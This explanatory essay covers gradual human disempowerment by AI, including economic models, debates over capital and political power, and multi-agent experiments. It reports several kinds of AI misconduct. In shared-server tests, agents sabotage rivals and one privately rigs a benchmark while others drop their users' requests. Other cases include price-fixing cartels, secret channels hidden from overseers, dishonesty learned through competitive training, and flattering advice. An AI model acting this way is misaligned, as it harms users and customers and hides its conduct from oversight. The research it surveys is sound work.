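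Governments depend on their citizens for taxes and for soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A government that needs less from its citizens may listen to them less. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its people's work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) predicts that governments that tax AI capital will become rentier states too, and says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

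That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens. They are better evidence that people can live comfortably and still have little say in how they are governed. Norway also has plenty of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any, which suggests that it matters whether democracy or oil comes first.

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) presents a formal model of capitalism in general, not of AI. The model is a game in which an elite decides how much income to share and everyone else decides whether to revolt. The elite shares just enough to make revolt not worth trying, so the threat of revolt determines how much people get even though nobody revolts.

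Suppose national income is 100, and a revolt has a 40 percent chance of winning people half of it and otherwise wins them nothing. A revolt is worth 20 to them, so the elite pays them 20 to prevent one. Now suppose AI raises national income to 1,000, but automated policing cuts the chance of a successful revolt to 1 percent. A revolt is now worth 5, so people get a quarter of what they got before, even though the economy is ten times as large.

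The threat of revolt also comes and goes, so people can't rely on promises an elite makes while frightened. They need to turn those promises into something lasting, such as the vote or constitutional rights. *Crisis without Collapse* cites research showing that European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 when the threat of revolution was high. The model assumes that elites share only out of fear, which is too bleak for many countries, but it suggests that people should secure their rights while others still depend on them. The token-tax proposal applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to.

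### Richer, with less to withhold

In a hypothetical economy with an income of 100, workers receive 60 and owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, receive 40. People own 90 percent of the capital, and AI-run companies with no human owner hold the rest. AI then increases total income to 1,000, while total wages and the division of ownership stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
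| Total income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 |
| People's income from capital | 36 | 846 |
| Total human income | 96 | 906 |
| Share people could withhold by not working | 60% | 6% |

People are more than nine times as rich, but a general strike now threatens 6 percent of income instead of 60. Strikes have clearly lost power, though wages are only a rough measure of it. A strike by everyone would have stopped nearly all of the old economy, and a few hundred power station technicians might still be able to stop much of the new one.

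Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome *relative disempowerment*, in which people keep their wealth, perhaps a great deal of it, but lose their share of influence. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and reach more people than before but are marginal within the countries around them.

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs. Suppose their share of capital in the example falls to 4 percent, so their income is about 98, up slightly from 96 at the start. Suppose also that they used to spend half their income on things that need a lot of land and energy, and that bidding by AI companies has since tripled the prices of those things. What people used to buy for 96 now costs 192, so they can afford only about half of it.

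Kulveit and colleagues think the relative kind is a harm because humanity would lose the ability to direct resources towards its own ends. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of AI researcher Beren Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* disagreed, arguing that a peaceful and gradual handover is much less troubling if AI agents deserve control of the future just as human children do. That depends on whether the AI systems have interests that matter, which we can't learn from an economic model.

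The example simply assumed that wages stay at 60. Economists have a standard way to work out when something like this would happen, and Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, apply it to AI. In a simple version of their formula, AI does *n* units of cognitive work for each unit that people do. People's share of the pay for all cognitive work is then

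1 / (1 + *n*^ω),

where ω measures how easily AI can substitute for people. It is negative if AI is a tool that needs a person to use it, and positive if AI can do the whole job.

| AI work per unit of human work | People's share if AI is a tool (ω = −1) | People's share if AI is a substitute (ω = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1% |

The same growth in AI therefore makes human work either the scarce input that earns nearly all income or an input that hardly matters. Earlier machines mostly belonged in the middle column, so two centuries of automation are weak evidence about AI that can do every task.

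If AI reaches the right-hand column everywhere, Growiec and colleagues expect computers, robots and other physical capital to become the bottleneck, and their owners to receive nearly all income. Ownership is very unequal. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour giving everyone capital or a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

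They also note that whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the rest of the income makes no difference to inequality within a country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that a country that hosts the owners of AI, such as the United States, needs almost the opposite policies from a country that pays those owners from abroad, such as the United Kingdom.

### How drift spreads

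Kulveit and colleagues doubt that, if AI takes over the economy, people could use the state to correct it, or use culture to correct the state, because influence between these systems can work against people as easily as for them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people have a similar reason to promote laws and attitudes that favour doing so. Competition between firms, as in Critch's Production Web, adds to the pressure to replace people.

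Redistribution can also move the problem from the economy to the state. Suppose a tenth of the population owns all the capital that people hold in the richer economy, and the other nine-tenths live on the wages of 60. The state taxes all capital income at 30 percent, which raises 282, and gives the money to the workers. Their income rises to 342, but 82 percent of it now comes from the state. They can no longer put pressure on the government by threatening to stop funding it, and whoever controls the budget can threaten to stop paying them. Kulveit and colleagues call this *shifting the burden*. Redistribution repairs the economy only if the state keeps acting in people's interests, at a time when it has less reason to.

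The researcher Tom Davidson, who criticised the whole argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, proposed a way around this. The state could use taxes on AI to give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. This would give people an income that didn't depend on each year's budget. But they would still need the state to protect their property, as Kulveit replied in the comments. One of his co-authors added that a worker who loses all their savings today can keep earning, while someone who loses their savings and can't earn may starve.

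Davidson also asked why the three systems, which start out serving people fairly well, wouldn't keep one another doing so. Rich people could pay for the culture they want and hire advocates to defend their rights. This is a fair question, because if the links between systems are neutral, as Kulveit and colleagues say they are, a system that serves people well can improve the others, just as a failing one can make them worse. Which effect prevails depends on which system fails first and how badly, and nobody has measured that.

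### What would researchers have to find out?

Gradual disempowerment raises four central questions: how to measure human influence, at what point people can no longer recover it, what distinguishes helping people from displacing them, and what it means to align an institution.

**Measuring influence.** Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular content people produce, and how complicated laws have become. These measures are easy to misread. For example, a director who approves every recommendation from an AI adviser without reading it would count as a human decision-maker. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

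Some candidates for a formal measure exist, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several:

- *POWER* is how well a person could do, on average, across many possible goals. The result depends on which goals the researcher includes and how likely each is. It also confuses control with luck, since someone whom machines supply with everything, whatever they do, gets a high score.
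- *Empowerment* is how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Someone whose four options reliably lead to four different results has two bits of it. This avoids the problem of luck, but a person choosing between four films scores the same as one choosing between four national budgets.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proposes that AI systems should try to increase human power. It warns that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause it. The paper also leaves out people's ability to affect one another's power, which is most of what politics is about.

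Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control without mentioning AI at all. To be in control is to be able to set attainable goals whose outcome isn't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This takes four things:

- the ability to choose goals and change them
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
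- parts whose own goals fit the overall goal well enough

Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If automated trading makes food prices unpredictable, a city may no longer be able to plan its school meals, even though no AI system controls those meals.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, whether by replacing a system or revising the arrangement.

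Such a point could exist even if the decline leading to it is smooth. For example, a public agency might lose six analysts a year and train eight new ones through a course it can run only while it has at least 20 experienced analysts. If a crisis cut its staff from 30 to 22, the agency would recover by two analysts a year, but a cut to 18 would end the course, and the last analyst would leave three years later.

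*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) builds a larger model around a threshold like this. *Policy myopia* is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower dangers. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select news to attract attention make this habit worse. Each crisis takes experts and money away from long-term work, and officials delegate more to AI because human deliberation looks slow, while the systems keep pursuing the values people gave them years earlier.

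In Sahoo's simulations, human institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if people have procedures for challenging AI decisions and reserve some attention for important problems. These dates depend on how quickly the model assumes expertise disappears and where it puts the threshold. Nobody has measured either in a real government, so the dates are not forecasts. AI might also make recovery easier by training new experts quickly. Sahoo's remedy is more useful than the dates. It would give agencies that work on prevention their own budgets, which couldn't be cut during a crisis. In the example, that would mean protecting the training course.

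**Help or displacement.** A mayor who relies on AI to design flood defences may have more control over the river than before. Davidson argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a very good thing, since people are often selfish and incompetent. The definition of control that Chin and colleagues use suggests asking whether the result would change if the people wanted something else. Suppose the town decided it preferred wetlands to walls. AI is helping the town if it would then get wetlands, but has displaced it if it would still get walls, even excellent ones. Displacement might come well before AI works alone, because, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues, people will probably first have to compete with teams of people and AI.

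**Aligning an institution.** An AI system that works for a government has to serve someone in particular. Kulveit pointed out in his reply to Davidson that if it serves the president personally, a republic starts to look like a dictatorship. If it serves the state as a whole, the officials nominally in charge may end up signing whatever it produces. Serving the voters is also difficult because they disagree and culture shapes what they want, so Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would be enough.

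They divide possible responses into four categories:

- **Measure the problem**, with indicators for each system and for how they affect one another.
- **Limit AI's influence**, for instance by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI may own and taxing the revenue it generates.
- **Strengthen human influence**, through faster democratic procedures, laws and research that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests.
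- **Align whole systems**, which they describe as fundamental research into how a civilisation of people and machines could keep serving people.

They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because a limit that costs money gives companies and countries a reason to evade it. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Would owners with honest advisers keep control?

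Davidson thinks they would. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They can have AI invest for them, and if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent. Like Shulman in the debate over the Production Web, he expects honest AI advisers to warn powerful leaders in time for them to make a deal. He accepts that most people could lose power to a small elite, but he guesses that a catastrophe that disempowers everyone despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

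Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) challenges the first part of this with a historical comparison. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land, which was most of the capital, and they controlled politics too. Within 100 to 200 years they were minor figures, even in countries that had no violent revolution. Millidge gives five reasons why human owners might do no better:

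- The most valuable capital may take a new form, as factories overtook farmland.
- Investors can't easily buy a share of everything, because most growth happens in new companies that they can't identify or invest in early.
- Owners can't capture all the value that others create with their capital, because they don't know how much it is worth to each of them.
- Whatever they fail to capture belongs to someone else, who can reinvest it.
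- Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, so ownership brings only limited control.

The fourth reason has a formula behind it. Suppose AI systems keep a share *ℓ* of the returns on people's capital, nothing flows back, and everyone reinvests at the same rate. When total capital has grown *G* times, people's share of it has shrunk to *G*^(−*ℓ*) of what it was. In the earlier example, capital income grew 23.5 times, from 40 to 940. If capital grew at the same pace, the result is:

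| Returns that leak to AI systems | Share of capital people end up with | Human income, including wages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 906 |
| 1% | 87% | 872 |
| 10% | 66% | 615 |
| 50% | 19% | 147 |

Millidge argues that keeping control of a growing economy is essentially impossible unless owners capture 100 percent of the value. That is true over an unlimited time, but a leak of 1 percent of new value hardly matters, because people's share halves only after total capital has doubled 100 times. With a leak of 50 percent, it halves after two doublings. Millidge suspects that existing owners capture less than half of new value today, which would put people in the bottom row or below it. Even there they would be richer than at the start, and Millidge agrees that most people could live very well while losing control.

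The comparison with aristocrats is weak in one respect, because they lost out to other people, who could legally own factories and keep the profits. An AI system can build up its own fortune only if the law allows it or nobody notices. Davidson saw no reason for competition to push toward AI systems having their own wealth, because a human owner can let AI run a business without oversight and still keep the profit. Millidge also sees little economic incentive to build fully independent agents, and he mainly recommends preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. Rules about what AI may own therefore matter a great deal in this threat model.

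If AIs don't own capital, the barriers to investing mostly divide people who can invest from those who can't. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A commenter replied that AI systems would face the same restrictions, so the winners would be the people with access. *Capital in the 22nd Century* predicts that more of the best returns will move into private markets. It concludes that, if the world becomes stable enough for the rich to keep their fortunes indefinitely, essentially only a global, highly progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

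Political power might protect people better than ownership would. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit doubts that formal power will remain effective. He observed that Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them.

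A commenter objected that British monarchs didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, which gave later monarchs good reason to give way. British history shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing power, but it is poor evidence that they lose power without noticing.

Another co-author answered Davidson that, even without deception or drift, leaders might knowingly accept a deal in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI systems take over afterwards. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others, since a more cautious leader might not keep enough power to matter later. To cooperate, they would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. The same co-author expected safe AI to perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competitors wouldn't use it even if they had it.

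Davidson answered that if leaders hand control to AI that doesn't represent them, the story depends on misalignment after all. But he found one version of the threat more convincing than he had expected. In this version, AI systems don't seek power but serve people imperfectly, customers prefer flattering systems to truthful ones, and companies stop offering the truthful ones. Even then, he thought society could deal with much of the problem as it appeared, because it would develop slowly and visibly. Dealing with problems as they appear is reasonable for reversible harms, but it is a poor plan if recovery has a threshold like the one in the agency example.

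Davidson's argument also depends heavily on what "aligned" means. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reaches the same end state as Kulveit and colleagues with a single AI system and no competition. The system's goal correctly includes human welfare, but it can still gain by removing people's ability to overrule it, because losing that ability reduces their welfare very little. People with an income of 906 and no say could be just as well off, by most measures, as people with the same income and a vote. Davidson's reply succeeds only if advisers protect people's power as well as their comfort.

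### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. They can also react to a prediction before it comes true, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it. Jedlička uses *social singularity* to mean a sudden break in society that is caused by the expectation of very powerful AI and could come before the AI itself.

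He is right that the mechanism needs more detail. Kulveit and colleagues name many pressures but don't estimate how strong any of them is or compare them with what unions, courts and voters could do. It is less fair to say that they ignore resistance, since they discuss regulation, protest and cultural adaptation and argue that each could fail or backfire.

Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the future safer, either. Jedlička expects major social conflict, and frightened governments might respond by automating their police sooner. But his criticism makes the timing of any backlash important. In the earlier example, people can withhold 30 percent of total income by refusing to work when it has doubled, but only 6 percent once it has grown tenfold. Protest is therefore most likely to work early, when most people are getting richer and have the least reason to join in.

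## What have experiments and usage records shown so far?

Nobody can run an experiment on whether a whole society would notice its loss of influence in time to protest. But researchers can put a few dozen AI agents into a simulated company or market and watch what goes wrong. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort such failures by the agents' incentives:

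- **Miscoordination:** Agents share a goal but fail to work together.
- **Conflict:** Agents have different goals and harm one another in pursuing them.
- **Collusion:** Agents cooperate when people need them not to, as when competing shops fix prices.

A bad result from a group of agents means little by itself, since a single agent might have done just as badly. The most useful studies therefore compare a group with a single agent, or change one thing about the group and keep the rest the same.

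### Agents that share a goal

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests that the company ran on its Claude models. In one, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also had private facts that should have led the group to choose the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. For most models, groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of 400 attempts, below the 50 percent expected from choosing at random.

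Human groups make the same mistake, because people discuss what everyone already knows and leave out the rest once they seem to agree. But groups running Mythos 5 scored about 85 percent, so a more capable model removed most of the problem.

In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Flooding a queue is a bigger problem when copies of one model do it than when one person does, because the copies tend to have the same idea at the same time. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name.

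Agents cooperated much better when the work was easy to divide. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and gave them a forum where they could review one another's findings. With the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models produce), or about 10 flaws per million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million.

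Part of this difference comes from where the agents looked. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas that the independent agents had to search, and inside those areas the two methods did about equally well. But the group chose where to look, built its own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, and the independent agents found 9 that the group missed.

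Building a game together is harder for agents than searching for flaws, because one agent's change can break another's, while an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's search. In groups of 80 agents, two older models each proposed around 900 changes and completed few of them. Some newer models finished most of their changes, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that both shared files and finished its changes. But all the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

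### Does an organisation behave as well as its members?

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with a team of agents running the same model on 12 tasks in which the profitable choice tends to be the unethical one. In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy advises a client on a problem taken from a real case that a US federal agency brought against a company. One client, for example, is a regional bank that wants higher profits. That task is based on the case against Countrywide Financial, a lender that had pursued higher profits through discriminatory lending.

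An AI software team worked on the other two tasks. One was to recommend news articles that would get as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories got more views than true ones. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model graded the consultancy's proposals for business value and for how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The researchers scored the software by running it and counting the false articles it recommended or the sepsis cases it missed. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's for two versions of Claude.

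| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused consultancy jobs more often, and a refusal gets full marks for ethics, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores in the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.1. Human raters, who didn't know which system wrote each proposal, also gave the organisations lower marks for ethics (0.38 on average, against 0.72 for single agents).

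The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when a manager splits up a job, the agent that projects the bank's income may never consider who gets refused a loan. Second, agents that raised concerns by email often got no answer, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced program itself. Adding simple review steps did not close the gap.

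This is a problem for Drexler's proposal, which relies on dividing work into bounded tasks and having critics check the results. In these teams, dividing the work led to the loss of an ethical constraint, because nobody had written it into the smaller tasks. A design might do better if critics can stop a proposal than if colleagues can ignore their objections.

The organisation's structure mattered little across the 90 versions that Shen and colleagues sampled, but the choice of model mattered a lot. Opus 4.5 almost closed the gap between single agents and organisations in two of the three settings. In the news task, it made both more careful by the same amount, so the gap remained. The GPT models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics in both conditions, and GPT-5 Mini had trouble following instructions such as the format for sending emails.

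The study therefore shows that a team can behave worse than one agent running the same model, but not that teams generally do. Shen and colleagues claim only that it can happen.

### Following the crowd

A group can also go wrong by agreeing too readily. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 50 agents to support one of two opinions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. At each step, one agent with no memory of earlier steps saw a list of everyone else's opinions and picked a side. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

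Two numbers were enough to describe how nearly every model behaved. The first, *h*, is how far the model leans towards opinion A, and the second, *β*, is how strongly it follows the majority. If *m* is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, the chance that an agent picks A is

½ (1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. A large majority for B makes *m* negative and can outweigh a lean towards A.

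Suppose *β* is 2, and 90 percent of a large group starts out supporting B even though the model leans towards A. The formula gives these results:

| Lean towards A (*h*) | Chance of picking A when the group is evenly split | Where the group settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | 94% support B |
| 0.3 | 77% | 99% support A |

The two models look similar when the group is balanced, but groups of one model stay stuck on the opinion it leans against, while groups of the other escape. The boundary for *β* = 2 is about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues found that groups could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with a Gemini model and about 30 percent with a ChatGPT model.

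An attacker could change a group's opinion on some questions by adding agents that never change their minds and then removing them. On a question about gender self-identification, 35 such agents reversed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 made no lasting difference. In a related result, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that some groups of 24 agents that had to agree on a word settled on the one their members had initially disfavoured.

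"Misaligned" is a strong word for these results. De Marzo and colleagues use it for any group that settles on the opposite opinion from the one it would reach if it started evenly split, and their pairs of opinions include cats versus dogs. The agents also saw only other agents' opinions, with no arguments or facts to check.

Agents that can check answers for themselves conform much less. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the six models that solved their tasks most reliably went along with the group 10.4 percent of the time. People did so 32 percent of the time in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments on group pressure. Models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest, so groups of agents are probably least trustworthy on questions that no single agent can settle.

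Making agents more stubborn would not easily solve the problem, because an agent sometimes needs to believe a colleague who contradicts everyone else, as in the hiring test. Anthropic also tested agents that had to choose routes using reports from four scouts and needed to distrust one that lied. As that scout lied more often, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent.

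### Agents with opposing goals

To study conflict, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The copies soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled rival accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's.

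With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end within four hours. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, although in some of these runs an agent first won by force and then undid its win. The agents explained their instructions to one another, removed the malicious code and often asked a person to decide.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers kept their agreement with the other agents by abandoning what their users had asked for. The agent working in Rust had reasoned privately about how to choose a measure that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust. A truce among agents can therefore leave a user worse off, and a user who wasn't consulted may not see it as a success.

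The three instructions were incompatible, so the setting made a clash likely, but no user had asked for malware. The sabotage was misbehaviour by individual agents. The setting did not force it, since different models behaved differently.

Competition can also change the agents themselves. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. Success came with more dishonesty, even when the models' instructions told them to stay truthful:

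| Contest | Gain from training | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These are relative changes, so an increase of 188.6 percent could mean that disinformation rose from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 in 100 to about 58.

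The result supports Hendrycks's argument that competition selects for deception, at least where audiences reward deception. It doesn't directly address the dispute between Critch and Christiano about whether aligned systems could still produce a disaster, because the training made the models less honest. The audience was also simulated, so the result doesn't show how much a real seller would lose in fines and reputation.

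Developers can sometimes reverse this kind of damage. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, after Anthropic trained it to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A developer whose customers want tough negotiators may be tempted to restore the training.

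### Agents that cooperate too well

In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents fixed prices with very little encouragement. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

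This experiment comes closest of all of them to a structural failure, because each agent pursued the profit it had been told to pursue and the harm would fall on customers. But an owner who also wanted the agent to obey competition law would not call it aligned. In the earlier market experiment by Pierucci and colleagues, enforced penalties reduced collusion but a written ban didn't, which suggests a remedy.

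Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, looked for collusion among agents that were supposed to help one another. The agents divided up jobs such as hospital transfers, software tasks and meetings, and the researchers opened a secret channel between two of them. They compared each run with one that had only a public channel. They used a language model to rate how collusive the conversation sounded, from 0 to 5, and a formula to measure whether the pair did better than the other agents, given the choices open to each.

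| Result across 19 models | No instruction to collude | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The pair gained an advantage | 11 | 15 |
| The conversation scored at least one point more collusive | 2 | 15 |

The top left figure is weaker evidence than it appears. If the secret channel had no effect, and each model was as likely to move up as down, 11 or more of the 19 would move up about a third of the time. Some of the private messages were also harmless, such as one in which an agent suggested that the two avoid doing the same job. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

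The more useful finding is that what agents said often didn't match what they did. Some agents planned to collude and then chose ordinary actions, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. Across models, the measures of words and actions had a weak negative correlation. An overseer who reads only the messages would therefore raise false alarms and miss real cases of collusion.

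The agents' power also affected whether they succeeded. In the hospital, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources reliably got what they wanted, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims against other evidence each significantly reduced collusion.

Agents have also opened secret channels outside such experiments. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in file names on an internal system they had broken into. OpenAI cleared the messages without noticing what they were, and the agents later rebuilt the channel. Anderson thinks being in a group probably made the agents behave worse, and reports OpenAI's view that training agents to take orders from other agents contributed.

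But Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted badly behaved agents as well as influencing them. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

### What one user hands over

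*Who's in Charge?* examines how people use an AI assistant, while the studies above all observe how agents interact with each other. It uses 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

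Because a transcript rarely shows what somebody values, the researchers mostly counted conversations with the *potential* to disempower the user, such as those in which Claude confirms a delusion, decides who is in the right in a marriage, or writes messages that the user sends word for word. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message.

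| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action that didn't fit their values | 0.018% |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 0.3% |

These shares are small, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried the most risk, with about 8 percent showing moderate or severe potential of some kind. For software development, which made up about 40 percent of use, the figure was below 1 percent.

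The true rates could be higher, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so. They could also be lower, because 0.076 percent of 1.5 million is only 1,140 conversations, and a rating model that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce about 750 false positives. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale that does not rule out errors of this size.

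Users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to others. This is some evidence for the version of gradual disempowerment that Davidson found most convincing, in which customers prefer flattering systems to truthful ones. Risky conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different kinds of people were leaving feedback.

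None of this measures a society's loss of influence. By design, the definition leaves out whether the world responds to what a person does. A citizen who knows the facts and votes by their own values is fully empowered in this sense, even if the government no longer needs their taxes and ignores their vote. Somebody who lets Claude write all their love letters could count as disempowered, yet may still have a job that employers can't do without.

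The two could be connected if deference extended to the decisions that steer institutions. To find out, researchers would have to study what people do outside their conversations with an assistant. For example, they could ask officials to write down what they want from a plan before consulting an assistant, then compare those notes with the plans the officials approve.

### An experiment that would isolate structure

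As Großmann conceded, such experiments haven't started with agents known to be aligned, so any harm could come from the group's structure, its members' flaws, or both. Swapping the model partly tests which is responsible. A better model removed most of the trouble in the hiring test, the fight over the server, and two of the three settings that Shen and colleagues studied, so the structure alone was not enough to cause the failure in those cases.

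A decisive experiment could use the earlier game in which firms gain by dropping human checks but all lose if everyone drops them. Ten agents would each run a firm for 20 rounds. The researchers would:

1. Write down in advance what each owner wants and which choices would serve that owner, given what the agent knows at the time. With only a few options per round, they could cover every case.
2. Run simple programs that always make one of the listed choices, and are therefore aligned by construction.
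3. Run language models in the same market and check every decision against the list.
4. Repeat both with an enforceable contract that commits all the firms to keeping their checks.
5. Replace one agent halfway through some runs, to see whether the market returns to its earlier course.

The two explanations predict different results:

| Agents | Contract available? | Harm if structure is the cause | Harm if flawed agents are the cause |
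|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | No | High | High |
| Aligned programs | No | High | Low |
| Language models | Yes | Low | High |
| Aligned programs | Yes | Low | Low |

Testing the language models beforehand would not be enough. Even 3,000 test decisions without a mistake would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that a model errs less than about once in 1,000 decisions. Each run has 200 decisions, so at that rate 18 percent of runs would contain at least one error. The researchers therefore need to check the decisions in the runs themselves. They should also report runs with errors instead of discarding them, because the runs without errors may be the ones where nothing difficult happened.

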